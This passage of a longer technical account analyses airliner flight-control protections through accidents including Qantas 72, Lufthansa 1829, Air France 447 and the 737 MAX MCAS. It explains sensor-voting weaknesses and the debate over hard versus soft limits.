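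The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took over. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly. The speed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating, so he flew by the standby instruments and the display on the other side of the cockpit.

At 12:42:27 the nose dropped suddenly, reaching 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost about 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in all. The acceleration, recorded at −0.8 g, threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The aircraft lost another 400 feet in a second, milder pitch-down at 12:45:08.

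At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened, and injuries were far more common and more severe among them and the people who were standing.

### How the filter let the spikes through

Airbus had designed the flight control software to cope with a faulty sensor. For most kinds of data, the software used the standard method of taking the median, or middle value, of three readings, so that a single wrong reading had no effect, however extreme it was. Airbus did not use this method for angle of attack because vane 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while vanes 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both vanes on the right could be wrong by a similar amount, making the median wrong too.

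The computers therefore used the average of values 1 and 2, and used the median only to check for errors. In simplified form, the algorithm worked like this:

1. Every 40 milliseconds, compare all three values with the median. If one of them stays too far from it for more than 1 second, reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. If value 1 or value 2 is too far from the median, ignore the current values and keep using the last good angle for 1.2 seconds.
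3. Otherwise, use the average of values 1 and 2, but limit how fast the result can change.
4. When a 1.2-second hold ends, use the average of the current values 1 and 2 once, without checking it against the median or limiting the change.

The weakness was in the fourth step. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulator with two spikes from unit 1, the second present when the hold ended.

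| Time after first spike began | Value 1 | Value 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| Less than 1 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held; unit 1 avoids rejection |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26° |
| 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | starts to fall gradually |
| about 3 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | low enough for the captain to regain control |

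Only spikes 1.2 seconds apart could pass the computers' checks. A single short spike would have had no effect, and the computers would have rejected unit 1 if the error had lasted longer than a second.

Averaging and a limit on the rate of change normally reduced the effect of an error, but they made this one worse. The computers would have switched to alternate law, which has no hard limit on angle of attack, if the angle they used had exceeded 30 degrees. The spike was 50.6 degrees, but averaging it with a correct value brought it down to 26. The rate limit, which keeps sudden errors out, then slowed the return to the correct angle. As a result, about 0.4 seconds of false data after the hold produced a nose-down command lasting about 1.8 seconds.

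That command moved the elevators by 10 degrees. The angle-of-attack protection supplied 4 of them, and the other 6 came from a function that counters the A330's tendency to raise its nose when it flies fast at a high angle of attack. This second function also works in alternate law, so removing the hard limit would have weakened the pitch-down without preventing it.

For redundancy, Airbus gave the A330 three primary flight control computers, each with two channels that check one another. Separate teams wrote the software for the two channels, which is a good defence against programming mistakes, but both teams worked from the same flawed specification. The channels eventually disagreed because they sampled the data at slightly different moments, and control of the elevators passed to another computer. That computer used the same algorithm, and the second pitch-down followed less than three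 minutes later.

### What the Qantas crew could and could not do

The captain's stick had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds in the first pitch-down and about 2.8 seconds in the second. A soft limit would have let him stop both sooner, but it probably would not have prevented most of the injuries, because the elevators moved abruptly and he could respond only after the nose had started to drop. Fastened seat belts would have protected the passengers better than a soft limit.

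The crew's greater difficulty was not knowing what was wrong. Unit 1 had marked its attitude and position data as faulty, but it was still sending its air data, including the spikes, as valid. The instruction in the fault message was to switch the source of the captain's attitude and heading display, and nothing indicated a problem with the angle-of-attack data.

The ATSB found that a unit with this fault continued to malfunction until someone shut it down. The crew could do this with an overhead selector, but no procedure called for it. They could not silence the warnings, and new fault messages kept pushing the old ones down the screen. They called the airline's maintenance centre by satellite phone. The engineers noticed that the messages had unit 1 in common, but suggested only that the crew could switch off one of the flight control computers, which had no effect on the warnings.

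The captain flew the rest of the way by hand, trimming manually and descending cautiously in case the nose dropped again. He landed at Learmonth 50 minutes after the first pitch-down. The investigators judged the crew's response timely and appropriate.

### The software fix and the rarity of the fault

Airbus first issued a procedure for crews who encountered the same fault. It then redesigned the angle-of-attack algorithm and reviewed how the software handled other data from the units. The ATSB was confident that the new design would prevent the same type of accident. The units' manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, agreed to improve their self-tests, which had not been designed to detect this kind of error.

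The investigators identified the mechanism behind many of the spikes but not what triggered it. The unit's processor had combined the value of one parameter with the label of another, so a different measurement could be labelled as angle of attack. They thought a software bug or electromagnetic interference was unlikely to be the cause. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a circuit, but they did not have enough evidence to tell.

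The fault had occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation. Only the 2008 flight is known to have pitched down as a result. The A330 and the related A340 had flown 28 million hours, so the rate was about 3.6 pitch-downs per 100 million flight hours. Although one event is weak evidence for a rate, the ATSB considered the figure acceptable under the certification rules for a failure that could cause serious injuries but was very unlikely to destroy the aircraft.

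The low risk of a crash was partly due to good design. Below 500 feet, the protection did not act until the angle had been too high for two seconds, and the computers would have rejected the faulty unit before then. In simulations just above that height, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing. Airbus's engineers had considered false readings near the ground, but their reviews, safety assessment and tests had missed the problem with spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

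### Lufthansa 1829 and the frozen vanes

Lufthansa Flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, left Bilbao in rain on 5 November 2014. Its computers excluded the only good source of data, whereas the A330's computers had failed to exclude one bad source.

According to BFU (2015), the interim report by Germany's accident investigators, all three angle-of-attack vanes worked normally at take-off. About eight minutes later, as the aircraft climbed through 19,500 feet in air at −35°C, vanes 1 and 2 froze in place. From then on, the flight control computers used a constant angle of about 4.5 degrees, regardless of the actual angle.

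The stuck angle-of-attack reading was harmless at first. But alpha-prot, the angle at which the protection begins, falls as the Mach number rises. Normally an aircraft needs a lower angle of attack as it speeds up, so it stays below alpha-prot. Here the reading could not change, so alpha-prot came down towards it.

The captain noticed the strip that marks alpha-prot rising unusually fast on his airspeed display. The co-pilot, who was flying, made the climb shallower so that the aircraft could accelerate. This would have been right if the aircraft had been too slow, but here it lowered the alpha-prot angle further. He then disconnected the autopilot. With the autopilot on, the protection activates only when the angle of attack is 1 degree above alpha-prot, but in manual flight it activates at alpha-prot itself. Alpha-prot had by now fallen to 4.2 degrees, so disconnecting the autopilot activated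 the protection immediately.

Under the protection law, the stick selects an angle of attack between alpha-prot, then 4.2 degrees, and alpha-max, then 5.8 degrees. This explains why the nose kept going down. To select 4.5 degrees, the angle the computers were reading, the co-pilot had to hold the stick (4.5 − 4.2) / (5.8 − 4.2), or about 19%, of the way back. If the stick was further forward, the computers would lower the nose to reduce the angle and, because the reading did not change, keep lowering it. As the aircraft dived and gained speed, both limits fell and the pilots had to pull further back. The real law contains other terms, but this simplified version fits what happened next. When the aircraft was level again at Mach 0.79, the captain had to hold the stick about two-thirds back to keep it there.

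Before that, the co-pilot had pulled his sidestick as far as three-quarters of the way back while the nose dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after disconnecting the autopilot, he said the aircraft was barely responding, and the captain took over and pulled fully back. They levelled off at about 27,000 feet, roughly 4,000 feet below where the descent had begun.

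### Why majority voting failed

During the descent, the reading from vane 3 moved further and further from the other two. The computers compared the three values and rejected the one from vane 3 because it disagreed with the others, even though it was correct.

This kind of comparison works well if sensors fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each vane has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sticking on any flight. If the failures are unrelated, two of the three will stick on only about 3 flights in 10 billion. But these vanes were the same model and had flown through the same rain into the same cold air, so a single cause could stop two of them at nearly the same angle. The calculation for independent failures does not account for that possibility.

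According to the ATSB, Airbus recognised when it developed the A330 that two similar wrong values would make the computers reject the right one, but it judged a simultaneous failure of this kind "extremely improbable".

Evidence against that judgement existed well before the Lufthansa flight. Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two vanes froze on an XL Airways A320 during a test flight near Perpignan in France. The Flight Safety Foundation traces this to water that entered the sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier. The vanes stuck at a normal cruising angle, so the computers could not detect the stall when the crew slowed down to check the low-speed protection. All seven people on board died. In 2012, all the vanes on an A330 became blocked in a climb and the protection activated as the aircraft's Mach number rose, according to an EASA directive quoted by 737Jock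 (2012) in the PPRuNe pilots' forum thread *How safe is (airbus) fly by wire?*. Investigators suspected the conical plates fitted to the sensors.

Other checks could also have supplemented voting. A working vane's reading varies over a long climb, a turn and a dive, so a reading that never moves is suspicious even if a second sensor agrees. The computers can also use the lift equation to estimate the angle of attack from the aircraft's weight, speed and load factor, then compare it with the vanes' readings. That estimate has its own errors, but ice on the vanes does not affect it.

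### Regaining control by switching off data

After levelling off, the Lufthansa crew confirmed that their airspeed was correct and looked for a procedure. Their handbook had none that fitted, so they began exchanging text messages with the airline's technicians.

| Local time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 08:05 | Captain levels off | Has to keep pulling back on the stick |
| 08:24 | Crew first describe the problem to technicians | Resetting two other computers has not helped |
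| 08:36 | Crew switch off air data unit 3 | No change; they switch it on again |
| 08:52 | Technicians suggest that vanes 1 and 2 are frozen | They propose switching off units 1 and 2 |
| 08:57 | Technicians suggest that unit 2 alone may be enough | |
| 08:59 | Crew switch off unit 2 | Alternate law; captain can stop pulling |

The crew first switched off the unit connected to the working vane. A fault message had named that sensor, presumably because its reading differed from the others. Switching off unit 2 worked because the computers had already rejected unit 3. With only one source left, the aircraft changed to alternate law and the angle-of-attack protection stopped. The autopilot and automatic trim worked again. The crew used the rest of the flight to practise with the systems and landed safely.

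Airbus published a procedure a month later, and on 9 December EASA (2014) made it compulsory for the A320 family through an emergency directive. It issued a similar directive for the A330 and A340. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015), the American version, repeats EASA's warning that in the worst case even full back stick might not stop the nose-down command. This could happen if alpha-max fell below the frozen reading, because the computers would then not aim for an angle that high at any stick position.

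The central instruction is "Keep on one ADR. Turn off two ADRs." An ADR, or air data reference, is the part of each unit that supplies speed and angle of attack. Crews must do this immediately if the nose keeps going down even when they pull back and the speed is above the lowest they can normally select. They must also do it if the alpha-prot and alpha-max strips on the airspeed display behave in certain abnormal ways. This second trigger gives them a chance to act before the aircraft pitches down.

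The crew do not have to work out which vane is wrong. They can leave any one of the three units on, because the aim is to remove the protection rather than to find good data. The aircraft then has no hard limit to prevent a real stall, as also happens when the computers lose reliable airspeed. The stall warning speed on the display may also be wrong. The condition about minimum speed therefore matters, because it makes a crew less likely to switch off the protection when they need it.

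The change to the manual cost American airlines an estimated $85 per aircraft. Airbus called it a temporary measure while it worked on a permanent solution.

A Boeing 777 would have been easier to handle with the same false readings. The column would have become heavier and the stick shaker might have activated, but the pilots could have pulled against the resistance and kept the aircraft level. They could then have disconnected the flight computers with one guarded switch. The advantage of a soft limit is clearer here than in any of the other accidents and incidents, because the pilots were right about the aircraft's condition and had time to act.

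### JetBlue 1230 and the A320 recall

The sudden descent of JetBlue Flight 1230 on 30 October 2025 is easy to mistake for another case of a flight protection triggered by false data. The A320 was flying from Cancun to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when it pitched down. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to the American investigators' account reproduced on the independent research site NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

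The French investigators' brief notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, says that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened during a switchover between the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. These computers calculate the movements of the elevators and of the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll.

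On 28 November, Airbus (2025) said its analysis of the event had shown that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The ATSB had considered a related explanation for the data spikes on Qantas 72 and warned that particle strikes were a continuing risk to airborne equipment.

EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025), issued the same day, identified the affected computer as ELAC B with software version L104. Airlines had to install version L103+, by replacing or modifying the computer, before the aircraft's next passenger flight. EASA warned that an uncommanded elevator movement could, at worst, exceed the aircraft's structural limits. A load limit in the software may not prevent this if the computer that enforces it is the one that has failed.

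The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half the A320-family fleet, according to TRT World's *Airbus races to restore fleet after record recall over software flaw*. About two-thirds of the affected aircraft needed only a return to the earlier software, according to industry sources quoted in Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025). Some older aircraft needed new computers, and the industry later reduced its first estimate of 1,000. Airlines did most of the work over one weekend, although the lack of serial numbers in Airbus's alert slowed them at first.

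The cause is less certain than the scale of the recall suggests. TRT World's sources called the link with the JetBlue flight "possible but unproven". The NTSB's account lists the design of the ELAC software only as a possible contributing factor, based on Airbus's preliminary assessment, and describes the investigation as ongoing. It does not give a probable cause or mention solar radiation. The remedy suggests that the software mattered, since older and newer versions are exposed to the same radiation.

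None of these documents describes a protection responding to a high angle of attack, or a computer refusing a pilot's command. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout. The incident is evidence about the risks of putting computers between the pilots and the control surfaces, which Boeing also does on the 777 and 787, but it is weak evidence on whether limits should be hard or soft.

### When a pilot needs to switch off a limit

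On the Qantas flight, the same faulty unit caused both false stall warnings and a false nose-down command. The captain could check the warnings against his other instruments and disregard them, but he could not disregard the command. A hard limit therefore needs better evidence than a warning does, because the pilot cannot compensate if it is wrong. Two sensors that agree may not be enough if the same ice can block both, and Boeing's MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time.

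Better evidence will never be perfect, so pilots also need to know in advance how to remove the limit without first diagnosing the fault. Airbus had provided the switches long before the Lufthansa flight, but the crew did not know that these would remove the limit, and they took 55 minutes to find the right one. If full back stick had failed to stop the descent, an aircraft descending from 31,000 feet at 4,000 feet per minute would have reached sea level in less than eight minutes.

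## When protection drops out: Air France 447

The Lufthansa crew of 2014 regained control of their A321 by switching off its protection. On Air France Flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, the computers dropped most of their protections automatically after ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, although its engines and flight controls were working. It crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

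Search teams took almost two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres underwater, but investigators could read both recorders. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, published its final report in July 2012.

### From iced probes to the sea

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, near the top of a cloud layer. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes before the trouble began, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The co-pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 hours of experience. The other was 37 and had 6,547 hours.

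A pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that helps measure airspeed. Computers calculate the speed by comparing the pressure of the air rammed into the tube with the pressure of the still air outside. When ice crystals block the tube, the two pressures become similar and the indicated speed drops sharply. The BEA gives the example of an A330 that is flying at 272 knots but shows 97. The ice usually clears within a minute or two.

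| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects; aircraft changes to alternate law; flying pilot takes over and pulls back |
| 02:10:16 | Colleague says they have lost the speeds; nose is rising towards 11° |
| 02:10:36 | Left-hand speed display recovers and shows 223 kt; aircraft is near 37,000 ft and climbing |
| 02:10:51 | Continuous stall warning begins; flying pilot selects full thrust and pulls back |
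| about 02:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 kt; aircraft soon peaks at about 38,000 ft |
| about 02:11:42 | Captain returns; stall warning stops; angle of attack passes 40° |
| 02:14:28 | Recording ends |

In the climb, the aircraft exchanged speed for height. If thrust exactly balances drag, an aircraft that gains a height h slows from V₁ to V₂, where

V₂² = V₁² − 2gh

At 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8, an A330's true airspeed is about 461 knots. A climb of 3,000 feet would by itself reduce it to about 380 knots. Air France 447 lost more speed than this because its engines were producing less thrust than level flight required and drag rose with the angle of attack.

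The last recorded values show how misleading the position of the nose can be. The nose was 16 degrees above the horizon, but the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet per minute with a ground speed of 107 knots, so its path sloped down at about 45 degrees. Ignoring wind, the air was meeting the wing at about 61 degrees, several times the angle at which it stalls.

### Which protections the aircraft lost

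The A330's flight control computers check whether the airspeed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second, a sign that several probes have iced up. On Air France 447, that check triggered the change to alternate law. The computers then rejected all three air data units, and the aircraft stayed in a version called alternate 2B for the rest of the flight.

This version removes the limits on angle of attack, pitch, bank and high speed, along with the softer functions that often replace the speed and angle-of-attack protections in alternate law. Only the load factor limit remains. The stick still commands load factor in pitch, but in roll it moves the control surfaces directly, so the pilot has to correct every roll disturbance himself. The message on the crew's screen read "PROT LOST", without listing which protections were gone.

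The automatic trim kept working, and as the flying pilot pulled back, it moved the stabilizer from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, where it stayed. Alternate 2B also lacks speed stability, so the aircraft can slow to a stall without anyone pulling the stick. The BEA thought this might have made the stall harder for the pilot to notice, since on a conventional aircraft he would have had to pull harder as the speed fell.

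The computers stopped limiting angle of attack even though the vanes that measure it were working well enough for the stall warning to use them. One likely reason is that the safe angle depends on Mach number, which the computers could no longer calculate. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the normal angle is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that sets off the stall warning. A limit based on a guessed Mach number could have been too high to prevent a stall, or so low that ordinary turbulence would have made the computers push the nose down.

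### Why the stall warning stopped

The A330's stall warning is a synthetic voice followed by a cricket sound. It failed the crew in two ways.

In the first few seconds, the pilots heard only two bursts of the stall warning, each lasting less than a second. The angle of attack that triggers the warning is lower at high Mach numbers. Ice in all three pitot probes made the calculated Mach number far too low, so the trigger angle jumped to about 10 degrees and the warning stopped. The BEA calculated that, with correct data, the warning would have sounded for several seconds.

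The second failure came after the 54 seconds of continuous warning. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, because the vanes need enough airflow to measure the angle properly. This rule prevents false warnings, and an A330 in normal flight never gets that slow. But at an angle of attack above 40 degrees, the air came from so far below that the forward-facing probes measured less than 60 knots, although the aircraft was moving much faster.

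When the flying pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the measured speed rose, the readings became valid and the stall warning started again. It stopped when he wrongly pulled back. The warning restarted ten times after 02:11:45, and the BEA found a matching nose-up input on two of those occasions.

This reversal came too late to have caused the crash, though it is sometimes treated as the cause. The crew had already failed to respond to almost a minute of correct warning, and the BEA doubted that even a crew who understood the situation could have recovered from an angle of attack of 40 degrees. The reversal probably did more to mislead the captain, who arrived in the cockpit about when the warning stopped.

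### The handover to the pilots

Eight months earlier, Qantas 72 had shown that a hard limit can be dangerous when it acts on false data, which is a good argument for making the computers give up control. But the pilots lost their airspeed readings at the same moment as the computers did, and they were less prepared for it.

The aircraft needed very little input from the crew. In a simulation for the BEA, an A330 left alone after the autopilot disconnected rolled gradually to the left, while its pitch and height hardly changed. The procedure for unreliable airspeed relies on this stability. Pilots switch off the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight directors, set a known pitch and thrust, and wait.

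Other crews had come through the same failure. In all 13 earlier A330 and A340 cases that the BEA examined, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft stayed within the flight envelope. Height varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from some deliberate descents. But there was no sign that any of the crews had carried out the procedure. The BEA also compared accounts from a wider group of incidents and found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant. The harmless outcomes had reassured Air France, Airbus and the regulators that the risk was under control, when they would have learned more by asking why crews had not followed the procedure.

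Regulators had classed a total loss of airspeed information as "major", a category below the two most serious, when they certified the A330. They assumed that pilots would steady the aircraft, diagnose the fault and then find the right procedure. The BEA pointed out that a sufficiently surprised crew can fail at the first two steps together, which leaves no other safeguard. After the accident, EASA's test pilots repeated the assessment in a simulator and confirmed the "major" rating. This is weak reassurance, because test pilots who expect a failure cannot reproduce the surprise that made this one fatal.

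### Why the pilot kept pulling

The BEA called the flying pilot's inputs "abrupt and excessive", but it found his first pull on the sidestick understandable. The aircraft had rolled suddenly, its nose had dipped by 2 degrees, and the iced probes had made his altimeter show a false loss of about 300 feet. The investigators had more trouble explaining why he kept pulling. They examined his seat and were reasonably certain that he was not sitting badly. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, or still acting on his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

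The displays did little to help the crew. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message about it. Instead, the screen filled with messages about the consequences. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. The flight directors disappeared and came back several times. Just before the continuous stall warning, they returned in a mode commanding a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, so following them meant raising the nose. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and that warning.

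The other pilot accidentally prolonged the false speed reading on the flying pilot's right-hand display by switching it to another source of air data just as the original was about to recover.

Some of the flying pilot's actions make sense if he thought the aircraft was flying too fast. He reduced thrust before the stall warning, and later set the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. His training had linked buffet (shaking of the airframe) with overspeed as well as with stalling, although the A330 buffets only near the stall.

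Critics of hard limits argue instead that years of protection had taught the pilots that an Airbus cannot stall. The BEA considered this possible for the flying pilot, who may not have grasped what alternate law meant even though his colleague had read it out. It had no direct evidence, since neither man mentioned a stall. The idea fits his use of full thrust with a raised nose. That response is close to the escape Airbus recommends near the ground in normal law, but in alternate law at 37,000 feet it produces a stall.

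The BEA's list of causes included the pilots' inputs and poor cooperation, their lack of training, the missing airspeed message, the flight directors and the difficulty of understanding alternate law. The BEA did not conclude that hard limits were a mistake.

### Manual skill and high-altitude training

The accident is often cited as evidence that automation erodes manual skill. The pilot at the controls had logged 368 hours in the previous six months but only 16 landings. The BEA also cites an internal Air France review, which had found that some long-haul pilots had poor handling skills.

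But there is stronger evidence that the co-pilots had never learned the skill they needed. Neither had trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised approaching a stall in the simulator, but at about 10,000 feet and knowing the warning was coming. One extra degree of angle of attack corresponds to a loss of about 5 knots on take-off or approach, but about 25 knots in cruise, so a pilot who learned at low altitude has little sense of how close the stall is in cruise.

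Automation is still part of the reason, because the autopilot does almost all the flying at cruising altitude. More hand-flown landings would not teach a pilot how an A330 responds at 35,000 feet. The accident is therefore stronger evidence for training pilots in the failures that return control to them than for reducing automation in general.

### Would linked columns have saved the flight?

On a Boeing, the control column in front of the other co-pilot would also have moved back. The BEA acknowledged that one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with a sidestick, and that darkness and cloud made the nose position harder to monitor. It did not list the sidesticks among the causes, and none of its recommendations calls for linking them.

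Linked columns would have been most useful in the first 46 seconds. The other pilot saw from his instruments that the plane was climbing and told the flying pilot several times to go down. The flying pilot agreed and eased the nose down, but not far enough, and the other pilot then turned back to the fault messages. A column still held back might have shown him, while there was time to push it forward, that the problem was not solved.

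The case is weaker after that. At 02:11:37 the colleague took control and moved his stick fully to the left, twice. He made no attempt to lower the nose, so seeing his partner's input would probably not have told him what to do. It might have helped the captain more. According to the cockpit transcript, less than a minute before impact the flying pilot said that he had been holding the stick back for some time, and the captain at once told him not to climb. A column would have shown the captain that input when he walked in, although the aircraft was already deeply stalled.

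A close precedent occurred on a Boeing in December 1974, when a Northwest Airlines 727 left New York with its probe heating off and ice gave the crew a falsely high airspeed. When the stick shaker started, they took the vibration for buffet from flying too fast and kept the nose up. The aircraft stalled, and all three men on board died. The pilots' control columns were linked, but both pilots had made the same mistake. Both pilots also pulled back at first on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM that lost its airspeed readings in 2003. When both pilots make the same mistake, feeling each other's inputs through linked controls only confirms it.

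Linked columns would probably have improved Flight 447's chances, but the evidence doesn't show that they would have saved it. A Boeing 777 would also have lost its protection, because its computers switch to a mode without it when they lose all airspeed data.

### AirAsia 8501

The loss of AirAsia Flight 8501 provides better evidence for linked controls. The A320 was flying from Surabaya to Singapore on 28 December 2014 with 162 people on board. A cracked solder joint in the unit that limits rudder movement kept producing a caution message. Indonesia's investigators concluded that, after the fourth message, someone in the cockpit cut the power to two flight computers, apparently by pulling their circuit breakers. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft changed to alternate law.

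The A320 rolled to more than 50 degrees before the first officer responded. He then pulled back, and the aircraft climbed steeply and stalled. The captain correctly pushed his own stick forward, but the first officer kept pulling, so their commands partly cancelled out. Everyone on board died. With linked columns, each pilot would have felt the other's opposing input.

The crew had removed the protection unintentionally while trying to clear a minor fault. A quick off switch would have helped the Lufthansa crew, but making a limit easier to remove also makes it easier to remove by mistake. A guarded switch used only to remove the limit would reduce that risk, since nobody would press it to clear a message about the rudder.

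### The acquittal and the appeal

In April 2023, a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It found that both companies had made mistakes, but it could not establish with certainty that those mistakes had caused the deaths. "A probable causal link isn't sufficient to characterise an offence," the judge said, according to Jowhar's *Air France and Airbus acquitted by French court in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*. Bir (2026) notes in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* that the companies remained liable under civil law.

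Prosecutors had asked the first court to drop the charges, but they appealed against the acquittal and in November 2025 asked for convictions. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus and fined each €225,000, the maximum. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". In her view, the companies could have avoided the crash if each had understood how serious the probe failures were.

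The accusations concerned probes and training rather than the design of the limits. According to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026), Air France was accused of not training its crews for iced probes, and Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines urgently or ensure that pilots were trained. Air France had already begun replacing the type of probe involved, modifying its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident. The new type did not fully solve the problem, since EASA later allowed only one of an aircraft's three probes to be of that type.

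The appeal court agreed with the BEA that the pilots' mistakes were partly predictable from what earlier crews had done. The word "solely" is harder to defend, because the BEA also found that EASA had studied the icing incidents before the accident and decided not to make airlines change their probes. Both companies said they would appeal, Airbus to France's highest court.

### Keeping protection after a failure

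Some of the BEA's recommendations were meant to make pilots better at taking over. It asked for regular practice with high-altitude stalls and for training that includes real surprise. It also asked regulators to consider displaying the angle of attack to pilots and to review the rule that silenced the stall warning at very low measured speeds.

Airbus's later changes leave pilots with less to take over. The A350 was its first airliner with an autopilot that could stay engaged through certain sensor failures. Airbus has been extending this to the A320 and A330, alongside the protections it has added to alternate law. Airbus argues that the crew can deal with the fault while the autopilot holds height and direction. On Flight 447, such an autopilot would have prevented the disconnection that startled the pilots, provided it could cope with three bad airspeed readings at once.

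The backup airspeed, available on all Airbus aircraft since 2021, addresses the missing data itself. Since lift equals the load factor n times the weight W, the lift equation can be rearranged to give the speed:

V = √(2nW / (ρ × S × C_L))

The angle of attack gives the lift coefficient, C_L, so airspeed can be calculated without the pitot probes. With its angle-of-attack vanes working, Flight 447 could have had a usable speed while the probes were iced, although the simple relation between angle and lift breaks down once the wing stalls. Frozen vanes, like those on the Lufthansa flight, would make the calculated speed wrong, but the pitot probes on that flight were working and their readings could have revealed the error.

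Airbus describes the added protections in general terms and does not specify which would still work if all three airspeeds were lost. If the protections work as intended, sudden handovers will become rarer, and pilots will have even less experience of them outside the simulator.

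## When Boeing's automation overruled pilots: the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 while their pilots were pulling back on the control columns, killing all 346 people on board. The computers were acting on false angle-of-attack data, as on the Qantas and Lufthansa flights, but these aircraft were built by Boeing, which had insisted that pilots should have final authority.

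No software on the 737 MAX sets hard limits on pitch. The control column moves the elevator through cables and hydraulic power. The pilots lost control because the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved a different and more powerful surface, the horizontal stabilizer.

### Why the new engines led to MCAS

In 2011, Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing decided it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete. Instead, it fitted larger engines to the 737, a 1960s design that sits low. The previous generation's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) attributes MCAS to this change and says the system was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

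At a high angle of attack, the engine casings produce some lift. Because they are ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, this lift pushes the nose up further. The effect showed in a wind-up turn, a steep, tightening turn that manufacturers must fly for certification. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back. Certification rules require a smooth transition. Boeing first tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

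MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down so that the pilot had to pull harder to hold the same angle of attack. Boeing's design philosophy relies on pilots feeling the approach to a stall through the column, and MCAS was meant to preserve that feeling.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. It aimed for "Level B" training, which an airline can give by lecture or computer. A function that made the new aircraft feel like the old one helped Boeing meet that aim, as long as pilots weren't required to learn about the function itself.

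### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The first version of MCAS activated only at high speed, and only when both the load factor and the angle of attack were above set values. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near the stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

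The force on the tail varies with the square of airspeed, so at half the speed the stabilizer has to move four times as far for the same effect. This explains the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, which is about fourfold. An aircraft approaching a stall at low speed is not pulling much g, so the extended version of MCAS could no longer require high g to activate. A high angle-of-attack reading was now enough to trigger it when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

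That reading came from a single sensor. The MAX has one on each side of the nose, and MCAS alternated between them from flight to flight without comparing them. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked in an email whether this left MCAS vulnerable to a single failure. The following June, another engineer asked about faulty data, and a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. But MCAS would keep operating if the computer accepted the faulty signal as valid, which could happen even when the sensor was off by 20 degrees.

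Boeing had already built a more conservative version of MCAS for the KC-46, an American military tanker. According to the House committee, that version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from ten aviation authorities and NASA, says the MAX version changed from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive" during development. The team suggested that poor communication may partly explain why nobody addressed the consequences of this change.

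### Why pulling the column did not stop it

An electric motor trims the 737's stabilizer. If the motor runs when it should not, pilots call it a runaway. On earlier 737s, they could stop a runaway by moving the control column the opposite way, which triggered switches that cut off the motor. Pilots did this almost without thinking, because they naturally pull back when the plane's nose drops.

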